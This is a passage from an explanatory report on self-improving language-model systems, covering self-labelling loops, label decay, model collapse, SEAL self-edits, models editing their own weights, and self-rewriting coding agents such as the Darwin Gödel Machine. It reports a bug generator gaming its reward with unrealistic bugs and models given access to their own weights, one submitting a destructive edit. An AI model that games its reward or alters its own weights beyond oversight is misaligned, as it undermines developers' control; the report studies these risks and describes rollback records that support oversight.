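| Own labels, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True labels, one round on puzzles with 2–3 people | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| True labels, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Own labels on 2–3 people, then true labels on 4–5 | 53.3% | 29.8% |

Three rounds of self-labelling did not quite match one round with true labels. The last two rows matter more for anyone building a loop, because they show that using true labels in the first round made no difference to the overall score when the second round used them. Self-labelling was good enough for the easy puzzles, so true labels became valuable only on the harder ones.

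The gap was much smaller for the 12-billion-weight model. In the best method, the model criticised its own wrong answer and tried again, and the researchers kept a pair only when the model judged the new answer right. This raised the score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for one round of training with true labels. Larger models may therefore need less outside help, though true labels added only 6.1 points to this model, which left less room for a gap.

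Self-labelling helped less on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 open-ended questions, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one benchmark and stayed at about 89% on an easier one. The questions had no checkable answers, so the researchers could not tell whether bad labels or unsuitable questions limited the gains.

### Pseudo-labels that get worse

R-Zero uses the Solver's most common answer as the pseudo-label, and labelling is harder here because the questions change too. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, as the Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third.

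The decline was steeper in a separate check that used Google's Gemini to grade the labels. The version in which one model played both roles did even worse.

| Round | Right labels, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Right labels, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
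| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

With two models, the score kept rising for three rounds while the labels got worse. A likely reason is that a majority vote is right more often than a single attempt. On the third set of questions, the Solver from the previous round got 45% right in single attempts, while GPT-4o judged 63% of the pseudo-labels to be right. Training the Solver towards the majority answer could therefore still help overall, even though more than a third of the labels were wrong.

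Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it wrote itself causes some of the eventual decline, because bad labels don't fully explain it. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while a model with 4 billion weights kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right.

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a newer system. With unguided self-play, the share of correct labels fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds, measured against human-verified answers. The model's average mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and dropped to 68.0% by the seventh.

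The remedy uses a separate model to compare failed solutions with ones that match the pseudo-label and identify the mistake, such as forgetting to check whether a solution lies in the allowed range. The proposer then writes new questions that test for that mistake. This raised label accuracy in the fifth round to 72%. Discarding questions on which the two most common answers had similar numbers of votes raised it to 75%, a gain of only six labels on 200 questions. The remedy delayed the decline in the mathematics score, which now peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round but still fell in the sixth and seventh.

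Labels do not get worse in every system. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), pseudo-labels on a pool of unlabelled problems became more accurate over three rounds, even as the system selected harder problems. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. Three to five rounds are too few to rule out a later fall, since scores for Wei and colleagues' improved system also rose for five rounds.

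### Tasks that become unrealistic

A self-training loop can go wrong even when every label is correct. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them. Automatic tests confirmed that each bug was real and each repair worked. The generator received the full reward for a bug that the fixer repaired in one to three of four attempts, and a small penalty if the fixer succeeded in all four or none.

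This reward does not favour bugs that a programmer might write. A generator could, for example, add a condition that breaks the program only for lists of exactly 17 items. The tests might catch this bug and it might be suitably hard for the fixer, but learning to repair such bugs would be of little use. Choi and colleagues found that the generator's bugs became harder and that the fixer got better at repairing generated bugs. On bugs from realistic sources, the fixer improved at first and later got worse, with the largest decline on bugs that people had written or edited.

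To measure this, they built a benchmark that keeps the programming tasks the same and changes only the source of the bugs. They tested the models on 127 tasks not used in training.

| Source of the bugs | Before training | Ordinary self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's faulty code | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistakes by a 7-billion-weight model | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
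| Mistakes by a 20-billion-weight model | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The ordinary self-play model in the table still beats the untrained one on human bugs because the researchers used a validation set to choose which version to test. The drift appears when training continues. The researchers also tried giving the generator and fixer separate weights, and self-play did no better, so sharing weights does not seem to cause the problem.

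Anchored self-play uses 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source. It rewards the generator for bugs that resemble them and mixes some of them into the fixer's training. Neither change did much alone, with average scores of 29.5% and 30.9%, but together they raised the average to 36.1%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped. Part of this gain comes from training on the same kinds of bug as those in the test. The advantage was much smaller on an outside benchmark of Python bugs, where anchored self-play scored 60.3%, against 58.7% for ordinary self-play and 55.0% before training.

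### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues' suspicion is about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. An example with a bell curve, or normal distribution, shows how this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. The curve has only two numbers to learn, its centre and its variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. We draw 100 values from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 values from the new curve, and repeat.

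The standard fit takes the average squared distance of the values from their own centre. This comes out slightly too low, because a sample always lies closer to its own centre than to the true one. For n values,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 values, the variance shrinks by an expected 1% per round, so after 100 rounds it averages 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with an unusually wide spread pull up that average, and about half of all runs end below 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% loss on average, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to a little over a third of the original. The centre also shifts at random, because each curve's random error carries over to the next.

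In language, the rarest material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words and each round produces a sample of 10,000 words. The sample has about a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will never write the word, and neither will any of its successors.

The standard reply is that developers don't have to throw the original data away. Suppose that the first 100 values stay in the pool and every round adds 100 new ones. By the kth fit, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, and

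expected new variance = (1 − 1/(nk²)) × old variance

The losses are now 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on. They shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. The expected squared error in the centre also stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after the first fit. Dey and Donoho (2024), cited by Qi and colleagues, showed that this π²/6 limit holds for a wide family of statistical models.

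Keeping the data bounds the damage, but the pool never contains more information about the original curve than the first 100 values did. The calculation also assumes that each model copies its data as faithfully as it can, whereas a self-training loop selects some outputs over others. If the loop's verifier makes the same mistake every round, keeping old data will dilute the mistake without correcting it.

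"Zero data" self-play has no original problems to keep, so the closest equivalent to keeping them is adding human-written ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, which runs R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on nine benchmarks, R-Few averaged 55.1% with an 8-billion-weight model, against 53.8% for R-Zero, and 49.9% with a 4-billion-weight model, against 47.9%. In these tests, adding a small amount of human material raised the average by only one or two points.

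### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even with a perfect verifier, researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. It may create new abilities, or it may only make a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

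pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises the chance per attempt to 20%, the model does twenty times better on single attempts, but its pass@256 rises by only about 8 points. Solving a problem that the model never solved before training is better evidence of a new ability than a higher success rate on single attempts.

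The sceptical case rests largely on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, known as Limit-of-RLVR. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), that study found that ordinary reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 while pass@k at large k stayed level or fell. The trained models became more reliable, but some lost rare solutions that the base model could still find. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in self-training, where pass@1 rose and pass@32 hardly changed.

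In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a solution the improvement happens. They compared a 4-billion-weight base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

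The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. When the researchers used the base model's own top choice at those positions instead, the score reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

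These results suggest that the base model could already carry out most of each solution and needed help at a few turning points. The results don't show that the base model already knew everything it needed, because the decisive tokens came from the trained model. Those tokens also had a large effect on what followed, nearly doubling the average length of the base model's responses from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

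Cai and colleagues, however, cite work from 2025 in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning enabled models to solve problems they previously couldn't. They think it usually fails to do so because problems with no successful attempts provide nothing to reinforce. They therefore gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limits of its ability. In each round, they chose 10 problems the model rarely solved and 10 just out of reach, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning.

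After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The models solved problems they previously could not solve in 256 attempts. But the teacher's solutions added outside information, so the result supports combining reinforcement learning with a few worked examples, not reinforcement learning alone.

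Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of ability, and some of the base models' success at large k may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues note that studies that also examine the reasoning have found more benefit from reinforcement learning.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics for ordinary reinforcement learning on small models, although a little outside help can extend what a model can solve. A self-training loop may therefore stop making progress once the model reliably solves what it used to solve occasionally. AlphaZero was less prone to this problem because it played both sides, so every game that did not end in a draw gave it a win to learn from. Even random play sometimes produces a winner, whereas a model can attempt a hard proof thousands of times without getting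 it right.

### Signs to watch

Variety can fall while scores rise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses from the trained model had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Different openings don't always lead to different solutions, so it helps to track pass@k at large k as well. If it falls while pass@1 rises, the model is losing solutions. The proposer's questions also need reading, because they can differ only on the surface. In Wei and colleagues' example of unguided self-play, a new question adds story text but no mathematical conditions.

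Rising scores from the loop's own verifier are a warning sign when nothing outside the loop confirms them. Wei and colleagues' system marks a type of mistake as "mastered" when the solver's answers to related questions agree often enough, but they note that agreement does not prove correctness. A developer can have people check a random sample of labels in every round. With 200 labels, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the check could detect a fall in label accuracy like R-Zero's, from 79% to 63%, but not a fall of two or three points.

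Held-out tests need tasks from the setting where people will use the model. Choi and colleagues' fixer kept getting better at generated bugs after it had started to get worse at bugs written by people. If held-out scores stay flat, a developer can add new source material, correct some labels or use a larger model, one change at a time, to find out what was limiting the loop. The developer should not also use the test results to decide when to stop training, because that makes the test part of the loop. Wei and colleagues used a separate set of 600 labelled questions to choose the best round and kept their nine benchmarks for the final measurement.

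## Letting a model direct its own weight updates

In the loops described so far, people decide how a model trains on the text it writes. They choose the text's format, the number of passes over it and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Several newer systems leave some of these choices to the model. The best known is SEAL, from MIT. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tests it mainly on learning facts from documents. The document supplies the information and the model chooses only the form in which to train on it, so the limit on what a model can learn from itself doesn't apply here.

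### SEAL's two loops

The inner loop makes one update. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this task is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the passage and the self-edit. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In symbols,

θ′ = SFT(θ, E)

where θ stands for the model's weights, E for the self-edit, SFT for the fine-tuning and θ′ for the copy's new weights.

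To keep this cheap, the program leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, it holds 16 million numbers. At the size SEAL uses, B and A together hold 256,000, or 1.6% as many.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program runs the inner loop three times on each one, averages the test scores and picks the best one for each passage. It then fine-tunes the original model on the 50 chosen self-edits and discards all the copies. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Meta used with Autodata, but found the training unstable.

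Training and testing a copy takes 30 to 45 seconds, which makes this reward much slower to compute than an ordinary verifier's check. One outer round needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 inner updates, which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. The researchers ran two rounds. People wrote the questions and reference answers, which come from the public collection SQuAD, and GPT-4.1 did the grading. After this training, the model can write self-edits for passages that have no questions.

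### What the self-edits gained

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each passage, and then trained the model on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
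| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, so the restatements produced nearly all of the gain. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is about seven questions, which is too few to show that its self-edits were better. Its lead in the second column is larger, but even the untrained model's statements did better than GPT-4.1's in that column.

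The wording of the request affected the score at least as much as the outer loop did, and a person can pick a better wording in a few minutes. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing what follows from it, the model scored 49.4% without the outer loop, which is already higher than SEAL's main result. Two outer rounds raised the score to 55.6%. Across five wordings of the request, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

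In a second task, the self-edit also set the training options. A 1-billion-weight Llama model saw a few examples of a grid puzzle and chose, from preset options, whether to add rotated or flipped copies, which learning rate to use and how many passes to make. After the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 before it. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a human-designed configuration could solve them.

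### When the model also writes the template

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues let the model write the request too. In each round, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model proposed five templates, each with an instruction for producing training text and settings such as the learning rate. It filled in the templates for 50 passages, and the loop rewarded the templates that worked best. One version of the system kept no record of earlier templates, while the other archived every template with its scores and showed the model the two best and the two worst.

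On 200 validation passages, the version without an archive peaked at 28.7%, about the same as SEAL's list-of-statements template at 27.9%. The version with an archive reached 45.1%, while SEAL's rewriting template scored 50.3% before any outer training. These scores aren't comparable with SEAL's published scores, because Cheong and colleagues used a different model and left the original passage out of the training text.

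Without an archive, the model settled on templates for generating metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. Such text probably omits many of the names and dates needed to answer the questions. The archive helped partly because the researchers had seeded it with SEAL's two best and two worst templates. None of the model's own templates ever displaced the top two, and its later ones mostly recombined those two, which people had already found.

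The archive helped the system recover from a bad start. The first validation template set the learning rate so high that the fine-tuned copies scored 4.4%. Training templates with similar settings then entered the archive as the two worst examples, and later proposals avoided them. But the five proposals in each round also became nearly identical, and by the fifth evaluation the score had fallen from 45.1% to 36.5%. The rewriting template's score also fell, to 40.7%, so repeated outer training did harm even when people kept the template fixed.

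### Forgetting after repeated updates

SEAL's main tests start each passage from a fresh copy of the model. A model that keeps learning would have to apply each update on top of the last, and new updates can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues made eight updates in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

Longer sequences are much worse. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, made 100 updates in a row and compared SEAL's procedure with their own, SCoL, in which the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers to update. SCoL's reward is

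r = a − λ × average of (b − c)

where a is the accuracy on the new passage. For each earlier passage, b is the accuracy just after the model learned it and c is the accuracy now. The number λ sets how heavily forgetting counts.

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
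| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty reduced forgetting, but after 100 updates SCoL still answered fewer questions about these passages than a model that had never trained on them. A fixed rule for choosing layers did almost as well, so most of what SCoL retained didn't depend on the model's own choice.

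SCoL did better on long documents. It processed them 2,048 tokens at a time, so documents of up to 64,000 tokens needed at most about 32 updates. On the longer documents it scored 37.0%, against 29.5% for a model that had not seen the document and 23.0% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. A few dozen updates may therefore be manageable where a hundred are not, although this test used only 20 documents.

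Another remedy is to collect documents and train on them together. That worked for SEAL with 200 passages, but in Wang and colleagues' version, joint training on 100 passages scored 26.5%, slightly below no training. A developer can also mix in replay text, which resembles what the model learned from earlier. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can write effective replay text itself if it has enough spare capacity. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task.

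### Updates that last for one question

A system can avoid forgetting by discarding every update after use. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes QueST, which trains the model separately for each question. The model first writes five similar problems with solutions. A program then trains an adapter on them for 10 steps, or 40 for the hardest competition problems, and the adapted model answers the original question. The base weights never change, and each question starts with a new adapter.

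Across six models, this raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 5.8 to 7.2 points. Some of the gain may not reflect better mathematics. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model started at 24.7%, far below the base version's 42.0%. That suggests the test conditions suited it badly, and a few training steps may simply have taught it to finish its answers in the expected form.

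QueST also has no verifier, so the model trains on whatever solutions it writes. In one of the paper's examples, the original question gives two alternate angles of a hexagon inscribed in a circle and asks for the third. Alternate angles of such a hexagon add up to 360°, so there is one answer. The model's practice problem changes the hexagon to a pentagon, gives the angles at B and E as 118° and 102°, and asks for the angle at D. No such rule holds for pentagons, and the angle could be anything between 62° and 140°, so any solution in the training data must be wrong or unjustified.

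A mistake like this affects one answer if the update is temporary. But the system then has to repeat the training for every question, and the improvement isn't lasting by Liu and colleagues' definition. A permanent update requires training only once, but any damage stays in the weights and affects the model that writes the next self-edit.

### Changing the network during training

SEAL and QueST keep the human-designed training method and network design unchanged. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes an agent that changes the training method while a network trains. The agent rewrites two programs. One computes the weight updates, and the other measures how training is going, for example by tracking the size of each update relative to the weights it changes.

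doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) extends this to almost everything in a training run. An agent inspects the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and responds by changing the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Its most unusual change is to write a short program and insert it as a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. Ordinary training then adjusts the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

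In one experiment, the company trained a network to carry out classical algorithms. The network handled inputs of the sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. An exact program applies the same rule at every size, so code should help most here. The agent may also have known these algorithms already and passed on that knowledge.

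Only one of the four experiments had a model redesign itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as the agent that modified its own network, added a code layer that reads the network's internal state. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, the AIME and the HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. The two competitions have about 60 problems in total, so the gain is roughly four problems.

doubleAI is reporting on its own technology and has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Maxwell, a system that rewrites programs as they run to make them cheaper, as Constantin (2026), in *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs*, reports.

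A model can also edit its own weights directly, without further training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and a limited number of test runs. In its best session, the 27-billion-weight model added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Fewer of its answers then hit the token limit, and its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 points. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edits after a final test on problems it could not otherwise use. The 9-billion-weight model had no final test and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

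### What to record so that a change can be undone

Different kinds of change need different records.

| Change | What to save | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary adapter | The question, the practice problems and the adapter | Delete the adapter |
| Permanent update | The weights before it, the self-edit, the settings and the random seed | Restore the weights and rerun the later updates |
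| Redesign during training | Full checkpoints, the order of the data, every version of the code and the step at which it took effect | Restart from the last checkpoint before the change |
| Direct edit | The old values of the edited weights | Write them back |

Temporary updates need records too, because the exact model that gave an answer no longer exists once the system deletes the adapter. If that answer turns out to be harmful, nobody can reproduce it without the practice problems and the adapter.

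Permanent updates are harder to undo because they build on one another. If a developer discovers that the 7th of 100 updates taught the model something false, subtracting that adapter removes its direct change to the weights, but the next 93 updates started from weights that included it. The only clean solution is to go back to the version saved after the sixth update and redo the rest from there. Redesigning the network during training raises the same problem, since the rest of the network adapts to each new layer. doubleAI also found that adding a layer midway has a different effect from including it at the start, so the record has to include when each layer was added.

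A developer can undo some direct edits to the weights using only a description of the edit. If the edit added 0.5 to each weight, subtracting 0.5 restores the original values, apart from rounding. Clipping lowers every value above a limit to that limit, so the developer can't recover the original values from the description.

The developer also needs test scores from before and after each update to know when to revert to an earlier version. SCoL's training keeps such a score for every passage, so a developer could see if the 60th update had damaged what the 12th taught. Cheong and colleagues' archive records templates and scores but not weights, so a developer can use it to find which strategy failed but not to restore the model. The developer must decide separately whether a person has to approve an update before it becomes permanent.

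Without records, even strong models struggle to reverse a change to a network's weights. A developer with a saved copy of the weights can reverse it completely by copying a file. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which cut its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix without seeing the original values, but its repair restored accuracy to only 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 42 small networks, each with two or three hidden, reversible faults. The agents had 25 minutes with each network and were not told that anything had changed. The best of 19 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most recovered between 10% and 38%. The agents usually found the faults, but often undid a correct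 repair because the score had not yet improved.

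## Letting a model rewrite its own code

An agent can also rewrite the code around its weights without changing the weights themselves. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, long before language models could write useful programs. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

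### From proof to testing

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task. The other, the proof searcher, starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal, and works through possible proofs. It makes a rewrite once it has proved that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code

Utility measures how well the machine will achieve its goal from then on. If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later.

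Such a proof would need axioms from which the machine's future behaviour follows, and nobody has such axioms for a network with billions of weights. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the requirement impractical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a seemingly useful new tool that runs tests. It may suit one agent's setup but confuse an agent in another, and the only way to find out is to try it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea until capable language-model agents arrived, and later systems replaced the proof with a test.

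Testing a code change can't guarantee, as a proof would, that the change is an improvement in every situation the axioms describe. A test score covers only the tasks in the test and depends partly on luck.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that starts with one simple agent. That agent consists of a language model whose weights never change and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files.

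Each cycle starts with a parent chosen at random from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance. The parent's model reads the records of its past attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature. The parent then treats this proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

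The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs, if a child solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. The program stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent, and discards the rest.

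One 80-cycle run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which instead changes its own tools while it works on a task.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The gain came from edits that a programmer might have made. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a particular string instead of rewriting the whole file. It also began to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt.

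These edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

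People chose the underlying models, the tests and the archive rules and kept them constant. They also wrote the procedure for proposing features, which the agents couldn't edit. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test limits how far such a system can improve, because only a higher score counts as progress. Once agents solve every task, the loop can't distinguish a child that is better than its parent from one that is equally good. Skills selected with one test can still be useful elsewhere. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

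### How luck can look like progress

A loop that tries many edits and reports the best score will show progress even if none of the edits does anything. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any task, and the loop tests 100 useless edits on 200 tasks each. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 100 such scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value:

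2.5 × 3.5 ≈ 9 points

The measured score would therefore rise from 50% to about 59%, but the winning agent would average only 50% on 200 new tasks.

| Useless edits tried | Best score too high by, with 50 tasks | With 200 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 23 points | 11 points | 5 points |

Adding tasks helps much more than reducing the number of edits. These figures treat every attempt as an independent coin toss. On a real benchmark, agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so luck matters less when every edit is tested on the same tasks.

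An agent that scores well by luck can also block real progress. If the loop replaces its current agent only when a new one scores higher, and the current agent got 59% by luck, an edit that truly raises the success rate to 54% has less than a one-in-ten chance of being accepted.

Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Even if the loop had tested 80 useless edits on only 60 tasks each, with a true success rate of 20%, the best would have scored only about 12 points above that rate. Luck probably inflated the Polyglot result, though. The best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the search tasks don't seem to have been easier.

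The remedy is to test the winning agent on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Shin (2026) added such a test to a loop in which coding agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts. But a fresh test has random error too. For a 4-point difference to equal two standard errors, a developer would need to test the old and new agents on about 1,250 tasks each.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

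The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding skill carrying over to editing agents. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system and the hope that coding gains will help with later edits and so compound. An agent that codes well may not edit agents well, so the system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* judges an agent by the scores of its descendants.

*Hyperagents*, from Meta and several universities, lets agents rewrite their own editing procedure. A hyperagent is one program that contains both the code for solving tasks and the code for changing agents, and it can rewrite either. In the main experiments, the underlying models, the tests and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stay fixed.

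The hyperagents' score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then tried two tasks unlike programming. In one, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
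|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing procedure | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The rise from 0% to 71% overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the correct format would be right about half the time, and a reviewing agent built by people scored 63%. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but nobody had to adapt the hyperagents' editing procedure.

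The robot test was a good check on memorisation because the agents wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the final test they had to write rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The robot nearly always learned to jump with the hyperagents' rewards, but often learned only to stand tall with those from the hand-adapted system.

The hyperagents also added tools for managing their own search. One recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving. Another stored their notes. For example, they wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two.

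### One research agent rewriting another

Weco AI's AIDE² edits an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives code and a measure to improve, such as a model's accuracy, and tries changes until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. If the new version earns the highest grade so far, the outer agent edits that version next.

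The inner agent sees only public scores while it works, but it is graded on hidden data. The budget is fixed, so a rewrite can't do better just by spending more. The outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing one.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

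Some of this rise could be luck, since there were 99 proposals, so the tests on other benchmarks matter more. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built one on all four of those benchmarks, which cover programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. Some of the largest gains came on the weather task, even though the search had included nothing like it. The version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so later rewrites did not help everywhere.

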